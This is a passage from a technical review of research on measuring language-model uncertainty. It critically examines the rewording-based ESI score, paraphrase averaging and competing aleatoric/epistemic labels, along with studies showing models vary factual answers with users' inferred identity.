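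In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested whether models answer different groups of real users differently. They took 8,011 conversations between people and chatbots, added the same question to the end of each, and measured the probabilities that Llama 3 and Qwen3 gave to "yes" and "no". They wrote the questions so that the right answer would not depend on the user's identity. In some subject areas, the models' answers differed between Black and White users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions, compared with about 5% expected by chance. On factual questions about politically charged subjects, older users were more likely to get answers that fit a conservative view.

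Some average effects were small. The largest average gap in the starting salaries the models recommended was just over $400. For medicine and law, Kearney and colleagues chose the questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence can most easily shift the answer. They did not separate style from content, so some users may have told the chatbot who they were. Because the final question was always the same, the experiment shows the effect of the earlier conversation, not of rewording the question.

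Yan, Wu and Le (2026) give more direct evidence that models use what they infer about the writer, in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They wrote pairs of conversations on the same topics, one with hints about the user's race, gender or age and one without, and ended each with the same request for five films. Five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters recommended significantly different films in 31 of 45 combinations of model and group. Hints that the user was Black or a child affected all five models, while hints that the user was White affected none.

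The size of the shift also correlated with a difference in the models' internal activity, with coefficients of up to 0.87. Removing that difference while the model wrote its reply could suppress the shift, which suggests that the difference was part of the cause. But the experiment does not test style alone, because the hints included references to food, hobbies and cultural events as well as slang.

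Together, these three experiments cover each step from a change of style, to a guess about the writer, to a different answer to a factual question, though none of them tests the whole sequence. They make it likely that some of the instability under rewording comes from models picking up real patterns in who writes what.

### The case for a truth fixed by meaning

Li and colleagues can reply that they never used replies in text as their standard. They define the ground-truth model as a function from the meaning of a question to a response, and they want a model to ignore the correlation between people's habits. Under this definition, two wordings with the same meaning have the same true distribution, so the key assumption is true by construction. Users may still care about a different distribution.

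For most factual questions, the right answer is the same for every wording. A doctor checked Kearney and colleagues' medical questions to make sure that the need for treatment did not depend on who had the symptom. If a model gives different users different advice on these questions, the fact that people in its training text did the same does not justify it. Tomov and colleagues estimated p* by counting facts in training text, and their estimate is also the same for every wording of a question.

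This reply would be stronger if people ignored wording when they judge a case. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared 36 medical students with four models on cases with altered tone or gender, and concluded that the students were steadier than the models. They measured this by mutual information, which is high when the answer to the original case predicts the answer to the altered one well.

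But this measure is unsuitable for answers that hardly vary. The models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests or other resources. A model that answered "no" to every version of every case would be perfectly stable but have a mutual information of zero. The students' higher scores on these questions are therefore weak evidence that they were less sensitive to style.

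The students also changed their recommendations when GPT-4 turned the cases into simulated conversations and then summarised them. They recommended managing at home over 30% more often, while the models' average recommendations barely changed. The experiment doesn't show whether the students were reacting to the change in form or to clinical details lost in the summaries, in which case they were right to respond.

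Defining the true distribution by a question's meaning also creates a problem for the theory, because further learning may no longer remove the epistemic part of the uncertainty. If a model's answers vary with wording because it has correctly learned which writers get which replies, more training on the same kind of text will not make the answers steadier and may make them vary more. The instability then reflects a mismatch between predicting text and answering questions. It is a good reason to distrust the answer, but it doesn't show that the model has failed to learn its training data.

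The meaning of some questions doesn't determine a single distribution over answers. The best five films to recommend depend on who wants to watch them, and the best explanation of photosynthesis depends on whether the reader is eight or eighteen. Rewriting such a question in a child's voice adds information that the original left out, as naming the race does for "Who won the race?" A change in the model's answer may therefore be an improvement.

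Testers could avoid part of this problem by keeping the register the same in every rewording, so that all the versions could plausibly come from the same person. That would make a change in the answers harder to justify. But it would also leave more shortcuts undisturbed, as synonyms did in the template experiments, and a model that relied on one would look more stable than it should.

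## Li and colleagues' uncertainty score based on rewording

Li and colleagues call their score ESI, short for "epistemic uncertainty quantification via semantic-preserving intervention". It measures how much a model's token probabilities change when the question is reworded, and they argue that it approximates the expected divergence over rewordings. The approximation can fail, because a model that makes the same mistake on every wording gets the best possible score. In tests on about 23,000 questions, ESI still predicted wrong answers somewhat better than most earlier scores.

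### Computing the score

The model first answers the original question by greedy decoding, taking the most probable token at every step. The software saves the answer and the probabilities the model gave at each position.

Li and colleagues then reword the question in one of two ways. In paraphrasing, a separate language model, DeepSeek-V2.5, writes five paraphrases. In letter deletion, each word has a 30% chance of losing one letter, but never its first or second. "Which city is the capital of France?" might become "Which city is the captal of Frane?" They make ten variants of this kind per question.

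The software puts the saved answer after each reworded question, runs the model over the whole text, and records the probabilities the model gives at each position of the answer. Because the answer is already known, a single pass covers all positions, whereas writing a new answer would take one pass per token.

At each position, there are now two distributions over the next token, one for the original question and one for the variant. ESI compares them by their Hellinger distance:

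D(p, q) = √( ½ Σ (√p(y) − √q(y))² )

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no tokens. Unlike KL divergence, it is symmetric and can't become infinite. To save time, Li and colleagues keep only the 100 most probable tokens from each distribution.

They then multiply each distance by the entropy of the original distribution at that position. This is meant to reduce the influence of uninformative words, which are usually easy to predict and so have low entropy. The score is the average over all positions and variants:

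ESI = (1/LN) Σ Σ Hₜ × D( p(· | x, y*₍<ₜ₎), p(· | x̃ₗ, y*₍<ₜ₎) )

Here x is the original question, x̃ₗ is the l-th of L variants, y*₍<ₜ₎ is the part of the saved answer before position t, N is the answer's length in tokens, and Hₜ is the entropy.

Suppose an answer has two tokens. At the first position, rewording changes the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.7. The Hellinger distance is 0.465 and the original entropy is 0.325, so their product is 0.151. At the second position, the probabilities change only from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.98 and 0.02, and the product is 0.002. With only this one rewording, the score is the average of the two products, 0.076.

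### Pairwise divergence as a stand-in for the truth

Li and colleagues justify the score by replacing the unknown truth with the model's own outputs, an idea they borrow from work on sets of models. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, trained six speech-recognition models and, for each language pair, ten translation models that differed only in their random seeds. One of their measures of disagreement was the expected pairwise divergence, the average KL divergence between two models drawn independently from the set.

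Schweighofer and colleagues gave this quantity a Bayesian justification. They start with many candidate models and the probability, given the training data, that each is the true one. Since any candidate might be the true model, they measure how far a chosen model is from each candidate and weight the result by that candidate's probability. Averaging over the choice of model gives the expected pairwise divergence.

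In one of their examples, pressing a button on a machine always lights the same lamp, which is either red or green. Before the first press, there are two candidate models. One assigns probability 1 to red and the other assigns probability 1 to green, so the expected pairwise divergence is infinite. The first press rules out one model, and the divergence drops to zero.

Model B, the earlier example that was exactly right on two wordings and far off on two others, shows how the average works. Suppose its four distributions came instead from four candidate models, each equally likely to be true. The average divergence from the truth would be 0.599 if the first or second candidate were true, 0.404 if the third were, and 0.580 if the fourth were. Averaging over the four candidates gives an expected divergence from the truth of 0.545, which, for these candidates and probabilities, equals the expected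 pairwise divergence.

Li and colleagues extend this "by analogy" from different models answering one question to one model answering different rewordings of the question. The arithmetic is unchanged, but the justification no longer applies. The probability that a paraphrasing model produces a given wording is not the probability that the answer to that wording is correct. There is also no reason to assume that one of the model's own outputs is the truth.

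Even for sets of models, the justification depends on strong assumptions. Schweighofer and colleagues assume that the true model is among the candidates. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) warns that such measures behave inconsistently when the candidates' probabilities are wrong or the set is small.

*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, which deals with questions about a supplied text, instead approximates the true distribution with an idealised model given a perfect prompt. This avoids treating the model's ordinary outputs as the truth, but the idealised model must also be approximated.

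### What pairwise divergence leaves out

A short proof shows what the replacement loses. Let p₁ to pₙ be a model's distributions for n equally likely rewordings, m their average, and p* the truth, which is the same for all of them. The divergence of any one output from the truth splits into two sums:

KL(pᵢ || p*) = Σ pᵢ(y) ln [pᵢ(y) / m(y)] + Σ pᵢ(y) ln [m(y) / p*(y)]

This holds because the two ratios multiply to pᵢ(y)/p*(y). The first sum is KL(pᵢ || m). In the second, the logarithm is the same for every rewording, so averaging over rewordings turns pᵢ into m. Therefore:

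mean KL(pᵢ || p*) = mean KL(pᵢ || m) + KL(m || p*)

The first term on the right measures how much the outputs vary around their average, and the second measures how far that average is from the truth. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, calls them variance and bias, and shows that a similar split exists when the truth is the first argument of the KL divergence, with a geometric mean replacing the ordinary average.

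The proof works for any fixed distribution in the place of p*. Putting each output pⱼ there in turn and averaging gives the expected pairwise divergence:

mean KL(pᵢ || pⱼ) = mean KL(pᵢ || m) + mean KL(m || pⱼ)

Schweighofer and colleagues prove the same equation for candidate models, and it doesn't include the true distribution. Pairwise divergence keeps the variance but replaces the bias with a second measure of how much the outputs vary.

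The table compares the two quantities when the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Model A gives 0.88 and 0.12 on every wording. Model C, introduced here, gives 0.1 and 0.9 on every wording.

| Model | Variance | Bias | Expected divergence from truth | Expected pairwise divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stable and nearly right | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0 |
| B: right on two wordings of four | 0.241 | 0.357 | 0.599 | 0.545 |
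| C: stable and wrong | 0 | 1.758 | 1.758 | 0 |

For B, pairwise divergence is close to divergence from the truth, because the average output is about as far from the other outputs as from the truth. But it captures none of C's error, so C ties with A for first place, although C is by far the worst of the three.

Pairwise divergence can also be too high. If a model is certain of one answer on half of the wordings and certain of the other on the rest, the expected pairwise divergence is infinite, even though the expected divergence from the truth is only 0.693 when the truth is an even split.

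The proof also shows that the expected divergence from the truth is at least as large as the variance across wordings, because the bias is never negative. For B, the expected divergence is therefore at least 0.241 whatever the truth is, provided that the truth is the same for all four wordings.

The Hellinger distance gives a similar guarantee. It obeys the triangle inequality, so the distances of two outputs from the truth must add up to at least the distance between the outputs. If rewording moves the output by a Hellinger distance of 0.4, at least one of the two outputs is 0.2 or more from the truth. A low score gives no comparable guarantee, because a model can be consistently wrong. Only experiments can show how often this happens, and therefore whether stability suggests that an answer is right.

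### From pairwise divergence to a single answer

ESI also differs from the expected pairwise divergence itself. Li and colleagues use the chain rule to turn the divergence between two distributions over whole answers into a sum over positions. At each position, the exact formula averages over every beginning the model might have written, but they use only the beginning from the greedy answer.

They call this a one-sample Monte Carlo estimate, but that requires a randomly sampled answer, which would give the right result on average. The greedy answer is always the same, so its error doesn't average out.

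Suppose that, with either wording, an answer starts with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time. Rewording has no effect on what follows "A", but after "B" it changes the next token's probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9. The exact divergence is 0.4 × 1.758, or 0.703. The greedy answer starts with "A", so the estimate is zero. Longer answers leave more room for such errors, which is one reason to be cautious about applying the results to them.

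Malinin and Gales had a related problem, because their exact calculation required samples from every model in the set. They also derived a version that needs less computation, using samples from the models' combined distribution. They note that this version's estimate doesn't approach the exact value however many samples it uses, though they think it may still be useful.

The next step fixes one of the two rewordings as the original question. Li and colleagues justify this by noting that the original is one of its own possible rewordings. But the result then depends on which wording the user typed. With KL divergence and model B, it is 0.485 if the original is the first or second wording, 0.523 if it is the third, and 0.688 if it is the fourth. Only the average over the four wordings is 0.545.

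Comparing the outputs for the reworded versions with the original output makes sense in the case that motivates the score, where the model is exactly right on the original wording by luck. The original output is then the true distribution, so another output's distance from it measures that output's error. But nobody knows in advance whether the original output is right.

Finally, Li and colleagues divide by the answer's length, replace KL divergence with Hellinger distance, and add the entropy weights. The derivation covers only the version with KL divergence and no weights.

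The weights can hide the failure that the score is meant to detect. Suppose a strong shortcut leads a model to give the right answer a probability of 0.999, and rewording lowers it to 0.001. The Hellinger distance is 0.968, close to the maximum, but the original entropy is only 0.008, so their product is 0.008. If the probabilities instead change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6, the distance is 0.142, but the product is 0.096. The smaller change therefore counts about 12 times as much as the larger one.

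The weights also bring back the uncertainty that the method was supposed to leave out. A question with several right answers can have high entropy even for a perfect model, and ESI then magnifies any small change in the probabilities. Li and colleagues report no results for a version without the weights, so it is unclear how much of the score's success comes from rewording rather than from the entropy of the original output.

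### Results on five question sets

Li and colleagues tested ESI mainly on four open models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Mistral Nemo (12 billion), and Llama 3 (8 billion and 70 billion). The prompt asked for an answer in one or a few words, so the results don't cover models that reason at length before answering.

The questions came from five datasets. SciQ has science exam questions and TriviaQA has trivia, usually with one right answer each. CoQA has questions about a passage that the model can read. AmbigQA has ambiguous questions with several plausible answers, and TruthfulQA has questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

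Li and colleagues judged whether an answer was right using BEM, an automatic measure of whether two answers mean the same thing, to compare it with a reference answer. One TruthfulQA question asks for the spiciest part of a chili pepper. BEM classifies "Placental tissue" as equivalent to a sentence that names the placenta, while word-matching methods reject it.

The strongest of the six main baselines was SAR, which samples several answers and gives more weight to the most relevant tokens and sentences. The table shows AUROC multiplied by 100, averaged over the four models.

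| Question set | SAR | ESI, letter deletion | ESI, paraphrasing | Gain of paraphrasing over SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 73.47 | 74.64 | 74.83 | 1.36 |
| TriviaQA | 81.27 | 82.09 | 83.12 | 1.86 |
| CoQA | 73.38 | 75.37 | 76.63 | 3.25 |
| AmbigQA | 72.82 | 74.92 | 76.30 | 3.48 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.65 | 68.66 | 69.33 | 3.68 |

The paraphrasing version beat SAR in all 20 combinations of model and question set, and the letter-deletion version did in 18. Paraphrasing added an average of 4.9 points for the larger Llama 3 model but only 1.0 for Mistral Nemo.

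Most of these differences are statistically significant by Li and colleagues' test, but that test only repeats the experiment with new samples of rewordings and answers. It doesn't measure how much the results would change with different questions. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so an AUROC near 0.69 has a standard error of about 0.02. Comparing two scores on the same questions cancels part of this error, and the results consistently point in the same direction, so the overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

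Li and colleagues think the gains are larger on AmbigQA and TruthfulQA because other scores wrongly count having several right answers as a lack of knowledge. This is plausible, but we can't confirm it from AUROC.

Paraphrasing an ambiguous question can also change what it asks. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) found that a language model may settle on one meaning when it rewrites such a question. Using these paraphrases instead of rewordings that ignore meaning lowered AUROC from 0.708 to 0.637. In ESI, a paraphrase that settles the meaning would change the true distribution, and the score would count the model's correct response to that change as instability. On AmbigQA, however, any such effect was too small to stop paraphrasing from doing better than letter deletion.

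Li and colleagues suggest that the passage in CoQA makes the link between question and answer clearer, and so harder for rewording to disturb. Their results for three further models are less favourable to ESI. On CoQA, another baseline, semantic density, beat both versions of ESI with Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Its lead over the paraphrasing version was 4.8 points with Qwen2.5 and 1.6 points with Qwen3. SAR also beat both versions with Qwen2.5.

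### Comparison with another paraphrasing method

The appendix also compares ESI with ICE, which samples answers to several paraphrases and measures the entropy of their combined distribution. ICE estimates total uncertainty, without isolating the part due to what the model has failed to learn. It beat both versions of ESI in six of the 20 combinations.

| Model | Question set | ICE | Better version of ESI |
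|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | TriviaQA | 82.74 | 81.38 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | CoQA | 73.90 | 73.70 |
| Mistral Nemo | TriviaQA | 85.91 | 85.31 |
| Mistral Nemo | AmbigQA | 77.00 | 76.99 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | TriviaQA | 85.74 | 85.19 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | TruthfulQA | 71.77 | 69.58 |

Li and colleagues mention only TriviaQA as an exception to their method's advantage, which they attribute to the dataset's low aleatoric uncertainty. That explanation doesn't fit the largest gap in the table, which is on TruthfulQA, where they expect ESI to do best. They ran ICE only once because of its cost, so the differences of 0.01 and 0.20 mean little.

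Averaged over all 20 combinations, ESI with paraphrasing gained 2.7 points over SAR, and ICE gained 1.2. So a method that doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty also improves on SAR when it uses paraphrases, and some of ESI's gain may come just from asking the question in more than one way.

### Speed and access to probabilities

With the smaller Llama 3 model, the letter-deletion version of ESI took 0.05 to 0.07 seconds per question, while SAR took 0.18 to 0.27 seconds and semantic entropy took 0.24 to 0.40. ESI already performs well with only two or three variants.

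The timings don't include the paraphrasing version, which usually has the better AUROC. Its speed depends mostly on the model that writes the paraphrases, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this model generally has to be large, which adds considerably to the computation.

ESI also needs token probabilities, though those of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position are enough for good results. Many commercial services provide these for text the model writes, but Li and colleagues report that services no longer provide them for text the user supplies. The fast method needs probabilities for user-supplied text because it feeds the saved answer back to the model as input.

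### Changing the rewordings

To test whether rewordings must keep the meaning, Li and colleagues replaced a random word in each question with its antonym, and AUROC dropped sharply. An antonym often changes the right answer, so an accurate model's probabilities should change too, and that change is no longer a sign of error. Scores based on edits that mostly kept the meaning, such as typing errors and paraphrases from a weaker model, still did better than SAR.

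The antonym result suggests that some changes to the input work better than others. But the letter-deletion result makes it less clear why ESI works. Deleting letters leaves the word order and sentence pattern unchanged, so it shouldn't break the kind of shortcut found in the sentence-template experiments, yet it produced about two-thirds of the gain over SAR that paraphrasing did.

Deleting letters may disrupt other shortcuts, such as a link between a particular word and an answer. A simpler explanation is that a model's probabilities are easier to disturb when it is unsure, whether or not it is using a shortcut. If so, the score would predict errors without identifying their cause. The extra gain from paraphrasing fits Li and colleagues' theory better, but it could also arise because paraphrasing changes the input more.

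Deleting letters from a larger share of words lowered AUROC on most question sets, as expected if the damage makes questions harder to understand, but it raised AUROC on TruthfulQA. Li and colleagues suggest that models have learned some misconceptions as genuine links between a question's meaning and a wrong answer, and that only stronger disturbance can break those links.

If this is right, the model gives a wrong answer because of what the question means, and rewordings that keep the meaning won't reveal the mistake. This is model C's failure in a real setting. Stronger deletion may help in practice, but it damages the meaning, so the derivation no longer applies.

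TruthfulQA also had the lowest AUROC of the five sets. With paraphrasing, a randomly chosen right answer got a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one in about three of every ten pairs, compared with about one of every six on TriviaQA.

The choice of distance mattered less. With KL divergence, which the derivation uses, ESI beat SAR on four of the five sets and was 0.04 points behind on SciQ. Hellinger distance did better than KL divergence on all five.

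Li and colleagues suspect that ESI works less well for small models, but their results show no simple trend with size. For Qwen3, which was the smallest model at 4 billion parameters, paraphrasing beat SAR by an average of 1.5 points, a larger gain than for Mistral Nemo, which has three times as many parameters. They also expect problems with long answers, where many correct but uninformative tokens can hide the important ones, and suggest splitting such answers into separate claims.

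### Predicting errors is different from detecting luck

The argument for ESI is about right answers that a model reaches by luck, but Li and colleagues count every right answer as a success in their experiments. A score that correctly flags a lucky answer as uncertain therefore gets a lower AUROC.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and 60 right, 15 of them by luck. A score that gives all wrong and lucky answers the same high value, and all other answers the same low value, meets the argument's standard exactly. A wrong answer ranks above a right one in three-quarters of the pairs and ties with it in the rest. Since a tie counts as half, the AUROC is 0.875. A score that is high only for the wrong answers gets a perfect 1, even though it misses all 15 lucky ones.

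If the lucky answers got higher scores than the wrong ones, the AUROC would fall to 0.75. This could happen with ESI, because rewording may completely change a lucky answer's probabilities but leave those of a firmly held misconception unchanged.

ESI could therefore get these good results whether it detects many lucky answers, a few or none. The results show that instability helps predict errors for these models and questions, which is useful for deciding which answers to check, but they don't test the claim that a low divergence on one wording can mislead.

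Researchers could test that claim by taking only questions that a model answers correctly in their original wording and checking whether ESI predicts failures on new rewordings. This would mainly show that instability on some rewordings predicts instability on others. For a stronger test, they could train a model with a known shortcut, as in the sentence-template experiments, so that they could tell which correct answers depended on it. If the claim is true, ESI should be higher for those answers than for equally confident correct answers reached without the shortcut.

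## Averaging a model's answers over paraphrases

ESI uses rewordings to judge one saved answer. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead collect new answers to several paraphrases of a question and pool them. They treat sensitivity to wording as overfitting, in which the model has learned to link answers to particular strings of tokens rather than to their meaning.

Their example is "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" A language model rewrites it as, for instance, "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" The model under test answers each version one or more times. If a meaning has m wordings, and Q(tᵢ) is the model's answer distribution for the i-th, Cox and colleagues define its distribution for the meaning as the plain average:

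Q(meaning) = (1/m) Σ Q(tᵢ)

Model B's probabilities for the first answer were 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 across the four wordings, and the first two were exactly right. Their average is 0.575. Averaging removes the variance across wordings and leaves the bias, so the divergence from the truth falls from 0.599 to 0.357. But it makes the answer worse for a user who chose one of the two good wordings, and it doesn't help model C, which makes the same mistake every time.

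### Do all wordings count equally?

The plain average treats every wording as equally likely. Suppose 90% of users split evenly between model B's two good wordings, and the other 10% split evenly between the two bad ones. The average weighted by use is then 0.835, and its divergence from the truth is only 0.020. Equal weights give more influence to the rare wordings, which may expose a shortcut.

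The average also depends on which wordings count as separate. If we add two trivial variants of the fourth wording that produce the same answers, the average over all six wordings falls from 0.575 to 0.45, which changes the model's preferred answer even though the model is the same.

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested five chat models on 120 tasks and found potential gains from changing particular features of a prompt, such as its vocabulary or syntax. The average will therefore also depend on which kinds of change the paraphrasing model favours.

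Cox and colleagues use Birkhoff's ergodic theorem to support their average. They place the wordings on a circle, give each an arc of equal length, and move around the circle in steps of a fixed irrational size. By this theorem, the share of steps that land on each arc approaches the arc's length, so the long-run average gives every wording equal weight.

But the equal weights depend on the assumption that the arcs are equal, and people don't generate paraphrases by stepping around a circle. The law of large numbers gives the same result when wordings are drawn at random with equal chances, and it also covers unequal chances. The code for the experiments, which xocelyk published as *paraphrase-uncertainty*, includes six ready-made paraphrases per question and draws from them without replacement. Six draws use all of them, so no long-run theorem is needed, and no such theorem can show that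 these six represent every way of asking the question.

### Variation between and within paraphrases

Answers can vary because the wording changed or because the model gives different answers to the same wording. The law of total variance separates the two:

total variance = average variance within a paraphrase + variance between the paraphrases' averages

To apply this to text, Cox and colleagues turn each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. They compute the variance across the answers at each position in the list, then add the variances. Unlike semantic entropy, this embedding variance can treat two answers as partly similar.

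With only two possible answers, the embedding can be a single number, 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second. If p is the probability of the first answer, the variance is p(1 − p). For model B, the variances within the four wordings are 0.09, 0.09, 0.21 and 0.16, which average 0.138. The variance between the wordings' averages is 0.107. The total is 0.244, which matches p(1 − p) when p is the average over the four wordings, 0.575 × 0.425.

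The prompt sensitivity ratio is the between-paraphrase share of the total, here 0.107/0.244, or 0.44. The ratio is 0 for model A, which gave the same probabilities for every wording.

The split also shows why it helps to spread samples over many paraphrases. With independently drawn paraphrases, the variance of the estimated average is the between-paraphrase variance divided by the number of paraphrases, plus the within-paraphrase variance divided by the total number of samples. For model B, twelve answers to one paraphrase give a standard error of 0.34, while one answer to each of six paraphrases gives 0.20 with half as many answers.

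### Results with 6 and 12 samples

Cox and colleagues used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They collected a fixed total of 6 or 12 answers per question from each model, divided between paraphrases and repeats. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to check whether answers were right. The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100 for GPT-3.5, with total embedding variance as the uncertainty score.

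| Total answers | Paraphrases × answers to each | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 × 6 | 79.0 | 66.8 |
| 6 | 2 × 3 | 82.9 | 68.2 |
| 6 | 3 × 2 | 84.3 | 68.9 |
| 6 | 6 × 1 | 84.9 | 69.6 |
| 12 | 1 × 12 | 83.5 | 69.2 |
| 12 | 2 × 6 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 12 | 3 × 4 | 86.4 | 70.8 |
| 12 | 4 × 3 | 87.4 | 71.1 |
| 12 | 6 × 2 | 86.4 | 72.0 |

Six answers to six paraphrases did slightly better than twelve answers to a single phrasing. Semantic entropy also improved with paraphrases, from 75.6 to 80.3 on TriviaQA with six answers, so most of the gain came from the paraphrases rather than the new measure.

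The other two models were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. With twelve answers, using six paraphrases instead of one raised the chat version's AUROC from 79.2 to 83.6 on TriviaQA and from 68.1 to 73.1 on Natural Questions. The base version, which was not trained for conversation, gained only 0.6 and 0.1 points, but it started higher, at 87.5 and 77.8.

Cox and colleagues also plotted accuracy for GPT-3.5. Paraphrasing improved AUROC without making the answers less accurate. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of tokens more random, also improved AUROC but made the answers less accurate. Adding irrelevant tokens or changing the system instructions helped less than paraphrasing.

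They describe these gains as better calibration, but AUROC measures only ranking. A calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70%. Halving every uncertainty score would leave AUROC unchanged, so these results don't show whether the averaged probabilities are accurate.

### Is the chat model more sensitive to wording?

The prompt sensitivity ratio was higher for Llama 2's chat version than for its base version in every setting. Cox and colleagues conclude that training after the base stage may cause overfitting to wording. They compare each ratio with a baseline of one divided by the number of answers per paraphrase, because averages over a few random answers will differ between paraphrases even if wording has no effect.

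But their formula adds a small constant, ε = 0.0001, so that the ratio still has a value when all the answers agree:

ratio = (between-paraphrase variance + ε) / (total variance + 2ε)

When a model gives the same answer all twelve times, both variances are zero and the ratio is exactly 0.5, so complete agreement counts as considerable sensitivity to wording. If Cox and colleagues computed the ratio for each question and then averaged it, as seems likely from the constant, a model could get a higher score just by giving consistent answers more often.

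This could account for much of the difference. Suppose neither version's answers depend on wording, but the base version gives twelve matching answers on 52% of TriviaQA questions and the chat version does on 64%. These percentages are invented to fit the first row below. The other questions get the baseline ratio.

| Paraphrases × answers to each | Base, reported | Base, no sensitivity | Chat, reported | Chat, no sensitivity |
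|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 3 × 4 | 38.0% | 38.0% | 40.7% | 41.0% |
| 4 × 3 | 44.2% | 42.0% | 46.3% | 44.0% |
| 6 × 2 | 52.8% | 50.0% | 53.5% | 50.0% |

This explanation doesn't account for a few points in the last two rows, so wording may have had some effect. But the gap between the versions could come mostly from the chat version repeating itself, which is plausible because Cox and colleagues cite earlier findings that such training narrows a model's range of answers. The chat version's larger gain in AUROC is better evidence that it is sensitive to wording, although new paraphrases may also help more when a model's repeated answers to one wording are nearly identical.

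### Ignorance or ambiguity?

Cox and colleagues call the variation between paraphrases epistemic and the variation within each one aleatoric. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the opposite labels. Li and colleagues compared its method, ICE, with ESI.

ICE starts with a question that may be ambiguous, such as "Who is the president of this country?" A language model adds clarifications, for example that the country is the United States or that it is France. ICE then splits the entropy of the pooled answers:

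entropy of the average = mutual information between answer and clarification + average entropy within a clarification

If the model is certain of a different president for each of two equally likely countries, the total entropy is 0.693 nats and the average entropy within a clarification is zero. Hou and colleagues attribute all 0.693 nats to ambiguity in the question, which is aleatoric uncertainty, and treat the entropy that remains within a clarification as epistemic.

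Each set of labels is right for some questions. In each of the four cases below, a model splits its answers evenly between two possibilities, so the total entropy is 0.693 nats.

| Case | Actual source | Label from Cox and colleagues | Label from Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer; the model is certain of a different answer for each of two paraphrases | model error | epistemic | aleatoric |
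| One right answer; the model is split on every paraphrase | missing knowledge | aleatoric | epistemic |
| Ambiguous question; the model is right about each clarification | ambiguity | epistemic | aleatoric |
| Two equally good answers; the model is split on every wording | several right answers | aleatoric | epistemic |

How to label variation between inputs depends on whether the correct answer changes. True paraphrases have the same correct answer, so any variation in the model's answers across them is the model's error. A clarification can change the correct answer, and a perfect model's answers would change with it. The formula can't distinguish these cases because it contains only the model's outputs.

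Even with real clarifications, Hou and colleagues' label depends on the model answering each one correctly. A model that confidently invents a president for each country gets an epistemic uncertainty of zero. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026), which adopts ICE's labels, notes that the epistemic part is zero whenever the answers agree within each clarification, and that a clarification may not fully resolve the ambiguity. Hou and colleagues also acknowledge that their epistemic part departs from the traditional definition and that they assume ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty.

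They tested the aleatoric label directly by checking whether it could identify ambiguous questions. On 200 questions from AmbigQA, it had an AUROC of 71.7 with clarifications from GPT-4, compared with 54.9 for semantic entropy. Its AUROC was 89.8 with the dataset's own clarifications, so their quality matters greatly. This is good evidence for the label when the inputs really are clarifications.

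In other experiments, however, Hou and colleagues used ordinary paraphrases as their "clarifications". For Natural Questions, they told a model to keep the original meaning, as Cox and colleagues wanted. They used these paraphrases to predict mistakes from the total entropy, which doesn't depend on the labels. They also applied the aleatoric label to a maths problem whose paraphrases had different answers. In the problem, John spends 6 hours boating, half that time swimming and 6 hours watching shows. "This was 30% of the time he spent", and he spent 40% sightseeing. If "this" means only the shows, he spent 8 hours sightseeing; if it means all three activities, he spent 20. The label is reasonable here because the paraphrases can settle an ambiguity in the original.

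Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, call variation in a model's answers across paraphrases "input ambiguity" and suggest asking the user to clarify when it is high. But one of their examples is the question of which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10 December 1993. The model's answers varied, although the question is clear and the user could add little.

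Their results also show that paraphrases don't always help predict errors. On TriviaQA, variation between paraphrases had an AUROC of 0.761 for Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, better than the 0.636 from repeated answers to one wording. For Llama 3 with 8 billion, paraphrases did slightly worse, at 0.705 against 0.731. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the AUROC for paraphrases was 0.518 for Llama and 0.334 for Gemma, the latter worse than guessing. The paper gives two different rules for judging answers correct, so the maths results need caution.

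The choice of label affects what to do next. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends asking for clarification when a request is ambiguous, and looking up information or deferring when the model lacks a fact. If only the wording causes the problem, the model may already have the fact, and averaging over paraphrases may be enough.

How well a variance predicts errors doesn't show whether it is aleatoric or epistemic. In Cox and colleagues' TriviaQA results, with four paraphrases and three answers to each, the between-paraphrase variance predicted errors with an AUROC of 87.0 and the within-paraphrase variance with 86.9. A better test changes one source of uncertainty at a time. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) did this for models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. With large models, giving the examples several possible answers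 raised the paper's aleatoric measure and barely affected its epistemic one, while an unfamiliar kind of question did the reverse. A similar test for paraphrases could vary a question's ambiguity and the model's knowledge separately.

### Inv-Entropy and the case for changing the input

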